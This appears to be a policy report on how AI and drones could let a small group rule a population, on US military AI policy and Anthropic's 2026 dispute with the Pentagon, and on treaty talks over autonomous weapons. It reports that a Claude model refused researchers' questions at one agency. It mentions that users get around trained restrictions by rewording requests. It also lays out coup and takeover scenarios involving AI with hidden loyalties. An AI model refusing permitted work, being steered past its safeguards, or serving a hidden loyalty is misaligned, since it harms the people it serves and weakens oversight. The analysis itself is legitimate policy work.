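By an old rule of thumb in counterinsurgency, controlling a hostile population takes about 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, or one million for a country of 50 million. The rule is crude, but the ratio in Xinjiang was comparable. The authorities there sent 200,000 officials into people's homes, about 15 for every 1,000 Turkic Muslims, not counting the police.

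Suppose that one machine replaces each of the million, and that one operator can direct 200 machines, roughly the number in China's televised demonstration. The ruler then needs 5,000 operators, or one for every 10,000 inhabitants, and could choose them all from a single home region.

The 5,000 figure includes only the operators on duty at one time. The table adds some of the other people who would keep the machines running. Only the first row's ratio has any basis in a demonstration, and the other ratios are assumptions.

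| Work | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the machines | 5,000 on duty, with 4.5 people to fill each post day and night | 22,500 |
| Repair | One technician per 50 machines | 20,000 |
| Charging, transport and spare parts | One worker per 50 machines | 20,000 |
| Factories | Machines last two years, and a worker builds 50 a year | 10,000 |
| Arrests, searches, prisons and decisions on the spot | One officer per 1,000 inhabitants | 50,000 |
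| Total | | 122,500 |

The total is about 25 times the first estimate. It is close to the 125,000 people needed for a million drones at eight drones per person, the ratio for the Chinese launch system described earlier, but that ratio was partly a guess too. The comparison also slightly understates the labor the machines would save, because a million human personnel would need other people to feed and equip them.

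The row for officers is the most important and the least certain. A drone can watch a street and shoot someone in it, but it can't search a flat, take a prisoner to a cell, question a neighbour, or judge whether people gathered in a home are plotting. A ruler with only drones would find it hard to do anything between threatening people with death and leaving them alone. Good humanoid robots might change this, but a robot would have to do much more to arrest someone in a crowded stairwell than a drone does to follow a camera image.

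Even 122,500 people is only an eighth of the original force, and this smaller reduction may be all that a ruler needs. If 1% of the population would support the ruler in anything, those 500,000 people could fill only half the posts in the human force, and the other half would go to people who might refuse orders. The same 500,000 could fill the posts in the automated force four times over. The argument's last step therefore requires only that AI reduce the number of people needed below the number of fanatics available, not that it replace everybody.

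A smaller force is also more vulnerable to the people who remain in it. If 5% of the machines broke down each week and the technicians stopped repairing them, half the fleet would be out of action in about three months. The ruler would have to watch these 20,000 technicians closely, and could afford to pay them very well.

### Would anyone stop it in time?

A country that made 200,000 machines a year would need five years to build a million, and most democracies would hold at least one national election in that time. People could see the factories, the budgets and the training grounds, and vote against the government or go on strike while soldiers could still refuse to shoot them.

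This is a good objection to the idea of a sudden takeover by drones, but armies have ordinary reasons to buy the same machines. The Pentagon is buying small drones in bulk because it fears a war with China. Replacing soldiers with machines may also save soldiers' lives. The public could watch the whole process and approve of it, and find out only later that the machines would obey an order that soldiers would have rejected. In an autocracy, people may see the build-up and be unable to stop it.

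Rival elites may be a better safeguard than the public. Generals, security chiefs, judges, regional governors and business owners would all lose power to a ruler who no longer needed them, and some of them control weapons or AI systems. A ruler would have to automate their organisations without alarming them. Dictators often manage something similar by dividing their rivals and moving against one group at a time, but this is dangerous and many have died trying.

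But the elites want a share of the power. If 20 generals and ministers jointly controlled the machines, none of them could become a dictator, but the population would still be helpless. A dispute among them could end in a civil war between automated forces.

### Countermeasures and strikes

People could also fight back by jamming the drones, shooting them down, or attacking the charging stations and data centres they depend on. Amodei replies that such defences would work only if the defenders had comparably powerful AI, because the attacker's drones and hackers would otherwise outmatch them. This seems too strong for crude sabotage, since a technician could cut a cable without AI. It is more persuasive for resistance that requires organisation, because people would have to plan it without the surveillance system detecting them.

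If Amodei is right, the outcome depends on who has the best AI and how large their lead is. He worries that the lead will grow, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. If a rival stays six months behind, the leader is twice as capable when capability doubles every six months, but 64 times as capable once it doubles every month.

Bostrom had suggested that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications make a long monopoly on such a breakthrough highly implausible. Rivals can catch up by stealing models, reading published research and hiring engineers away, which supports his view. But he was thinking of the time needed to rearrange world politics, and a plotter who already holds high office might need the monopoly for only a few weeks.

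Strikes are probably the population's best remaining way to resist. A ruler needs food, electricity and revenue, and drones can't bring in a harvest or repair a substation. Soldiers can force people to dig ditches much more easily than they can force an engineer to do good work.

This protection lasts only as long as the ruler needs the workers. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Even if he is right, farmers, electricians and lorry drivers would keep their leverage for longer than office staff, because machines are further from being able to do physical work. If AI and robots eventually produced most of a country's income, its ruler could, like the rulers of some oil states, rely on revenue that doesn't require the population's cooperation. People could then no longer restrain the ruler by refusing to serve or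 to work, and they might have lost both powers within a few years.

A small minority may never have had much leverage of this kind. A government that wants to expel or kill 2% of its people can usually do without their labour, so a strike helps them only if others strike on their behalf.

### Doubts about speed

Nobody knows when AI could replace the people in the staffing table, or whether it will. Amodei admits that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines, and that many effects on society could come several years after the technology. The powerful AI he describes has no body, but it could control existing machines and help design better ones. The pace would still depend on factories, batteries and armies, and the Pentagon's Replicator programme fell well short of its target.

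Slow progress would delay the danger and give legislatures more time, but it would not refute the argument. Parts of the danger also require much less than powerful AI. Language models can already read messages in bulk, and a navy or police force could give a few people control of its machines long before those machines were highly intelligent. The doubts count most against Amodei's view that the danger is urgent, and against any scenario in which a small group goes from ordinary jobs to absolute power within months.

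### China and the charge of self-interest

Amodei's decision to put China first is open to challenge. The evidence of repression there is strong, but the campaign in Xinjiang used enormous numbers of people. Beraja and colleagues, who measured how face recognition reduced protest, don't think the government's stability depends mainly on AI. Caplan describes China since Deng Xiaoping as authoritarian and no longer totalitarian. He argues that many authoritarian governments survive because they provide reasonable prosperity, so their officials can see the outside world without losing heart. Such a government may not want to watch every citizen all the time, even if it could.

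Amodei also combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the Chinese government would use powerful AI to tighten its control at home, which its record makes likely. The second is that it might use AI to dominate other countries, perhaps the whole world. Surveillance cameras in Xinjiang are poor evidence for the second claim, which Amodei supports mainly by describing what such AI would make possible.

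The order of his list looks doubtful for a sudden coup. A coup that relies on AI with hidden loyalties, or on exclusive access to AI, is easiest where people build the best AI, and he says the United States is ahead. China is a better candidate for gradual repression, because its government already has the power, the records and the police. He acknowledges that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

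Amodei's own position is also a reason for suspicion. Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and he wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. A warning that AI could conquer the world also makes an AI company sound important. He concedes that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to discuss the danger from such companies, and he places that danger last of the four. A sceptic could fairly place it higher, since the people who train a model are best placed to give it a hidden loyalty.

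These interests are a good reason to discount his ranking and dates, but they have little bearing on the argument about cooperation, which others with no company to promote have also made. In 2008, Caplan worried about permanent tyranny, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count the leaders of AI projects among the possible plotters.

### A balance of power between countries

Some of the objections suggest that the danger would be manageable if no country got too far ahead, because the United States, China and perhaps others would each have powerful AI and none could conquer the rest. Amodei replies that this might produce the world of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which three rival empires can't defeat one another and each oppresses its own people. Citizens would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with, and a foreign government strong enough to deter an invasion can't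 easily rescue another country's population.

Caplan is more hopeful about a divided world, as long as part of it stays free. He argues that free neighbours make a tyranny look bad and can overtake it if it isolates itself.

AI could weaken both effects. A regime that isolated itself used to stagnate because its people couldn't borrow ideas from abroad, but millions of capable AI systems might supply enough new ideas at home. The embarrassment worked on human officials, some of whom travelled, compared their country with others and lost faith in the regime. If a regime replaced most of its officials with software, far fewer people in government could lose faith this way.

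## Company and national limits on military AI, and the dispute of 2026

Armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, so those companies have some say in how governments use it. Anthropic tried to keep the Pentagon from using its models in two ways, and in 2026 the US government blacklisted the company. If suppliers can't set such limits, Americans depend on the Pentagon's own policy and on the laws Congress passes.

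### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In 2018 American officials explained it as judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. This doesn't require manual control, so a commander could comply without ever seeing what the weapon attacks.

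The directive allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review each one before the armed forces develop or deploy it, unless it is exempt. As CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out, the directive doesn't require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack.

Cyber weapons and semi-autonomous weapons, including drones with terminal guidance, are exempt from the review. DefenseScoop (2023) lists other exemptions, including supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones, and non-lethal weapons that don't use physical force. These exemptions cover only attacks on objects, so a weapon that picks out people by itself still needs the review. However, the deputy secretary of defence can waive it for an urgent military need.

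Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is. As of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through it, and in January 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether any had, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Either the armed forces had proposed nothing that needed a review, or they kept the reviews secret. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide developers, but experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it imposed no major new limits.

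The directive applies only to the Defense Department, so it doesn't restrict the police or immigration agencies. A defence secretary can also rewrite it without asking Congress.

### How the Pentagon's policy shifted in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine but didn't publish it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a person starts an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

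The Pentagon replied that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The directive classifies automatic missile defences as autonomous weapons, so the statement can be true only if the Pentagon doesn't count those defences as AI.

President Trump told the military in June to speed up its use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a fuller copy of the Bloomberg story published by Formosa Deportiva. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by late November, so the 2023 directive remains the latest public version.

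The US Government Accountability Office found in October that some Pentagon AI projects didn't follow the department's guidance on responsible AI. It questioned officials on ten of the more than 300 projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the guidance, and three didn't know whether anybody would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidance had filled only three of its ten posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, when a gap in monitoring plans matters less. But the guidance is only a memo, so project teams aren't bound to follow it.

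### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, for military operations in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but early in 2026 Anthropic refused to remove the two restrictions, as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* recounts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

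The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. That would make the restrictions easy to accept, but the intention could change under a new secretary or in a new war. "All lawful uses" is also a broad term. The directive allows autonomous weapons that pass the review, and American agencies can buy phone locations and other personal records from data brokers without a warrant. An AI system could combine those records into detailed profiles of millions of people.

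### What the government did

On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. They ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products. They banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

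Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, the judges gave less weight to "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" than to interference in how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

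The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply chain security law (FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

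The California court called the government's evidence "slim". It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The D.C. Circuit found instead that the order before it resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public statements. The judges accepted that the Pentagon had skipped the procedure the law requires before excluding a supplier, but called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought that this law also required malicious intent.

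The Pentagon kept using Claude after March, which fits poorly with its claim that the risk was urgent. It set a deadline of 30 September for ending all work with Anthropic, almost seven months after the designation. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in mid-September the Pentagon was still preparing to move the last classified work to other models. The Pentagon could fairly answer that nobody can replace software immediately during a war.

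### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

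In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to take Anthropic's case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and appeals courts grant few requests for the full court to hear a case.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts. A contractor has to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing. The California ruling still blocks the wider designation.

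### Should a company or a government decide?

Americans can vote out a president who misuses the army, but not the head of an AI company. If every supplier could set its own conditions, commanders' planning software, drones and satellite links might each come with a different list of forbidden missions. The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view, that weighing the risks of new technology is the secretary's job. Giving AI companies a veto also carries a risk, because a company that can stop an army from acting has some control over it.

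The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. It cited the model's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break the company's terms, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic later fixed the refusals, but a commander could reasonably want more certainty that the model would cooperate.

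On the other side, a company can normally turn down work, and a customer who dislikes its terms can buy elsewhere. Anthropic's doubts about reliability also have some support from the Pentagon itself. Six of the ten officials the GAO questioned said their teams had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and the new targeting doctrine calls for ethical guidelines that it doesn't contain. Although the government was elected, Congress had not voted on whether the military should use AI in either of the two disputed ways.

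Democratic control is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier. The government had a much weaker case for punishing the company, because democratic control is a poor reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude in work that has nothing to do with the military.

The ruling could have a larger effect on the models that armies buy. Soldiers sometimes refuse orders to fire on their own country's people, and a company could train an AI system to refuse such orders too. The D.C. Circuit held that the government may exclude a supplier because its model might refuse during operations, even if the company means no harm. This gives companies that want military contracts a strong reason to train their models to refuse less, although the judges were not considering illegal orders.

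### The terms other companies accepted

Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the Pentagon can do with AI. In May, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to use their AI on classified networks. It has since added a version of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, to its staff's AI platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

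OpenAI's published terms are close to Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement in which OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology for "mass domestic surveillance", "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for "high-stakes automated decisions". The Pentagon seems to have accepted from OpenAI much of what it rejected from Anthropic. Perhaps the full contracts leave more to the Pentagon's judgement than OpenAI's summary suggests. The dispute may also have been more about who would decide how the technology was used than about surveillance and autonomous weapons themselves.

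OpenAI's wording leaves large gaps. A model that ranked people for officers to approve as targets, as Lavender reportedly did in Gaza, would not be directing an autonomous weapon. It might not be making "high-stakes automated decisions" either, if a 20-second human check counts as a human decision. The ban on domestic surveillance doesn't protect people in other countries, and "mass" could mean a thousand people or a hundred million.

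ExecutiveGov's account of the May agreements doesn't give the terms that Google or xAI accepted. A company can easily change a promise that isn't in a contract. Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, and dropped both pledges in February 2025.

A contract is harder to change, because both sides must agree. But a company can enforce it only if it finds out about a breach, which is difficult on a classified network. In its ruling, the D.C. Circuit assumed that Anthropic might have no access to its models after delivering them. A supplier in that position couldn't see a forbidden use or switch the model off. It could sue if somebody leaked the details, or refuse to renew the contract, though the government might then call it a supply chain risk as well.

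The restrictions a company trains into a model remain in place wherever the model is used, so they don't depend on the company learning how it is used. But users may get around them by rewording a request, as in the nuclear experiments, and the Pentagon can ask for a model without them. Vincent reports that the Pentagon has begun using advanced models tuned for military work.

### What Congress has done

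Members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI in 2026, and the one with the best prospects is part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. The draft would write the directive's review and its requirement of human judgment into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish them alone. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and require records of how it selected its targets. Such records could have settled the arguments about what the drones in Libya did, if investigators had been allowed to see them.

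The draft would do little to slow the building of autonomous weapons. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. For realistic testing, it relies on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

The draft would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that provision out. The draft's protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in other Democratic bills.

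None of this had become law by mid-November, when the House and Senate were still negotiating the final text. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will take over the committees in January 2027. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate draft, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The language therefore has a fair chance of returning if this year's bill fails, although Trump could veto it.

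A defence bill wouldn't restrict the agencies most likely to watch Americans at home. The Department of Homeland Security has its own policy against improper large-scale monitoring with AI, but its chief AI officer can waive any part of it, including that ban. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman, a lawyer at a civil liberties group, said that nobody independent would review such a waiver and that it need never expire. In September the department's immigration agency signed a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. The agency said its rules would apply to any AI the contractor used.

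### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed AI law, but it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It does apply to ordinary policing, and forbids police to use live face recognition in public places except in certain cases, such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. A government that wanted to watch its opponents might try to avoid the Act by classing the surveillance as national security.

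Britain has no statute on autonomous weapons. Its 2022 defence policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That wording is about as flexible as the American phrase, and ministers can change the policy without a vote in Parliament.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, not systems that the army or police build for themselves. A 2017 law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work. A Chinese AI company that refused the army, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, would have no independent court to appeal to.

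## Treaty talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to November 2026

A government can change its own policy on autonomous weapons at any time, and that policy doesn't restrain its enemies. Campaigners have therefore wanted a treaty from the start. After 12 years of talks, governments agreed in November 2026 to write an international instrument by 2028, but not on whether it would be legally binding.

### How the talks began

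Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in a November 2012 report. In April 2013 it and other organisations launched Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that still leads the campaign. Diplomats first discussed autonomous weapons in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate agreements, called protocols, on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty want to add one on autonomous weapons.

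The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. This rule has kept the main military powers in the talks but made progress very slow. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, which affirmed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, but created no new obligations. In the early 2020s governments were discussing options that ranged from a treaty to no new measures, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They were still divided in much the same way in 2026.

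In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a binding treaty by 2026. A month later the CCW gave its group of experts a more modest task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts were to list what an agreement might contain and leave open whether it would be a treaty.

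The group met formally for ten days a year over three years, while drone makers in Ukraine revised their products every two weeks. The annual meeting of CCW parties in November 2025 set the dates for the group's last two sessions, skipped its general debate and ended after 31 minutes, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records. In March 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said governments would realistically miss Guterres's deadline, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

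### What the Red Cross wants to ban

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks governments to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The many other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but governments would limit their types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of their use.

A weapon is unpredictable in this sense if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects well enough to obey the law. An unreliable weapon isn't necessarily unpredictable, since a commander can plan for a drone that falls into an empty field one time in five. A drone that rarely fails but occasionally attacks something nobody expected is harder to use lawfully. The law already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can limit, so this ban would mostly make an existing rule more specific. Governments would still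 have to decide how much unpredictability is too much.

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people goes further than existing law. It would outlaw weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to that of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. It would also outlaw any weapon whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law.

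The ICRC also wants to limit the targets of the remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Unlike the civilian bus in the ICRC's example, these are unlikely to be in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

Applied to weapons in recent wars, the proposal gives these results:

| Weapon | Result under the ICRC's proposal |
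|---|---|
| A warship's automatic missile defence | Legal within limits |
| The radar-hunting Harpy | Legal within limits |
| The quadcopters in the 2024 "Terminator" test, if the account is true | Banned, because they looked for soldiers |
| The drone that looked for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, if it chose its own target | Illegal use, because such tanks are not military by nature |
| A piloted drone or one with terminal guidance | Not covered, because a person chooses the target |

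The proposal would therefore not restrict most of the drones used in the war in Ukraine. Complying would still be hard for armies, because infantry are among the most common targets at the front and jamming makes it harder to attack them with piloted drones.

The ICRC points out that the CCW banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. But armies gave up little, because they had plenty of other ways to fight. Landmines are a less encouraging precedent. Many countries gave them up, but Al-Monitor notes that some European governments have recently left the treaty banning them because of threats from Russia.

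### The votes at the United Nations

Supporters of new rules have also used the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Its First Committee, which includes every UN member, votes on disarmament resolutions in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on them in December.

| Year | Where | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Full Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | Full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
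| 2025 | First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted no on 29 October 2026. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that abstained, according to The Times of Israel. The United States had voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, then against in 2025.

Each resolution was more demanding than the last. The first mainly requested a report on governments' views. The 2025 UN draft resolution praised the experts' running draft as "a significant milestone", and the 2026 resolution called for negotiations. Support still held up well, although the United States withdrew its backing.

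Voting in favour is easy for a government, however, because these resolutions don't oblige anyone to do anything. Fewer governments publicly said that they were ready to negotiate under the CCW on the basis of the experts' draft. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted over 40 at the start of the March 2026 session and over 70 at the end, after a group of African states joined. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) found that 66 of them were CCW parties. By September, the number of CCW parties had risen to 70, about 55% of the total, which would be enough to win a vote if the CCW held them.

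### What the experts agreed in September

On the evening of Friday 4 September, hours before the group's mandate ended, the chair suggested that the delegates "stop the clock" and keep working. They adopted their report early the next morning. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus. Under the CCW's rules, consensus means only that no party objected.

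In den Bosch called the result "monumental", and it settles some long disputes. Its working definition of lethal autonomous weapons is based on what a weapon can do, so the Kargu-2 would count if its software can choose targets, even when a pilot is flying it. The report also says that people must exercise control and judgement to keep the weapons' use lawful, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

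But the group removed a lot to get there. Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions during the session. The table combines its account with statements that Norway, Ireland and the ICRC made at a preparatory meeting a week later, taken from the United Nations transcript.

| Subject | In earlier drafts | In the final report |
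|---|---|---|
| Weapons with effects that users can't anticipate | A ban on their use | No specific ban |
| Technical standards | Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | All four removed |
| Significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets | A person must authorise them | Left out |
| Legal review after a weapon is modified | Included | Left out |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | No reference to design and development |
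| Ethical considerations | Mentioned | Removed |

The loss of the required legal review after modifications may matter most. Without it, the approval for a drone with terminal guidance could still apply after new software lets the drone choose targets, which would make it a very different weapon. Traceability also matters, as the unresolved case in Libya showed.

The report also refers to humanitarian law where earlier drafts referred to international law more broadly, which makes it less relevant to policing.

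Governments disagreed about how much of the prohibitions remained. France told the preparatory meeting that the report contained "clear prohibitions", while Brazil said the group had diluted them and Cuba said it had eliminated them. The ICRC's delegate said the report mostly restated general rules instead of giving practical guidance to people who develop and use the weapons. The report also lacked the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, which was already missing from the draft that the chair circulated in July.

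Turkey accepted the report but put strict conditions on record. According to a United Nations transcript from 4 September, its delegate said that wherever the report uses the word "must", it only restates obligations governments already have. The delegate also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. If other governments read the report the same way, they have agreed on how to describe the problem but on few new limits.

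### An argument about word order

The experts spent much of their last week on how to order three words. Earlier drafts required "human judgment and control", but the final report requires "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer clearly applies to "control".

Israel had objected to the old phrase because it could suggest that a person must keep controlling a weapon after launch. Its delegate said that a person can also exercise judgement when designing the weapon, setting its limits, planning the mission or deciding to activate it, according to a United Nations transcript. Singapore gave the example of air defence, which leaves no time for a person to step in usefully. The United States had argued earlier that "human judgment and control" was a new term, not a requirement of existing law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

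Supporters of the old wording worried about the opposite problem. Bangladesh warned that "indirect" control could become merely remote or procedural, and that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could make safeguards optional. Canada, by contrast, said the draft's measures were neither existing obligations nor a list that every government had to follow in full.

The two sides' positions were closer than their slogans. The ICRC agreed that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. People can control the effects by limiting the weapon's targets, area and running time before they launch it. A ship's missile defence can easily meet that standard, but a drone searching a city for people probably can't, under either side's wording.

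### Why some governments oppose a binding treaty

**Russia** thinks existing law is enough. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons. He would let each state decide what form human control should take. Russia still wants the CCW's experts to keep meeting, and thinks discussing the subject anywhere else would be counterproductive.

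The claim that autonomous weapons reduce harm could be true of a well-designed weapon used carefully. But Russia appears to have tested its own self-targeting drones in attacks on a city. The ICRC also replies that today's most technologically advanced wars have caused widespread destruction and have not improved outcomes for civilians.

**The United States** also prefers to explain existing law in more detail. It praised the September report but said the experts still needed to work out how the law applies to autonomous weapons and when governments should review modified ones. It asked for several more years, longer or more frequent sessions, subgroups on technical and legal questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Before the review conference, it proposed a five-year process to produce a non-binding instrument.

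This fits earlier American policy. In February 2023, at the first international summit on military AI in The Hague, the United States launched a political declaration under which governments should test such systems carefully, keep senior officials involved in high-risk uses and be able to switch the systems off. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. Later summits in Seoul and the Spanish city of A Coruña also produced only non-binding texts. Such texts can help willing armies adopt good habits, but governments can legally ignore them.

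Israel told the preparatory meeting that the report does not prejudge what kind of instrument, if any, should follow. Israel is willing to continue discussions under the CCW.

**China's** position is less clear. It says it supports developing rules within the CCW and wants a mandate that everyone can accept, but it abstained in the First Committee. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In a 2022 paper to the CCW, China proposed banning only weapons that meet every one of a strict set of criteria, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would require China to give up very little.

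**India** says that the technology is still changing quickly and that rules should not impede legitimate research or "stigmatise" it. It points out that countries face different threats. It wants more time for deliberation and does not want a competing set of rules outside the CCW.

Most of these governments are developing autonomous weapons themselves, so their legal arguments also suit their military plans. North Korea, which voted against the resolution, announced an AI-equipped torpedo shortly before the review conference. Arguments that serve a government's interests can still be valid. The American point about modified weapons, for example, concerns a real difficulty, because an army may update its drones' software every few weeks and can't hold a full legal review each time.

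### The case for binding rules

Supporters of a treaty accept that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. They say it leaves gaps, partly because it binds people and states, not machines, as In den Bosch summarised their view in ThePrint. If a weapon attacks civilians in a way its commander could not have foreseen, it may be hard to hold anyone criminally responsible. A treaty could address this by making it illegal to launch a weapon whose behaviour the commander can't predict.

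Austria told the preparatory meeting that without common rules each country would interpret the law for itself. New Zealand argued that a treaty would set the same obligations for all its members and last longer than national policies. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office has also warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get hold of weapons that target people unless governments prohibit such weapons.

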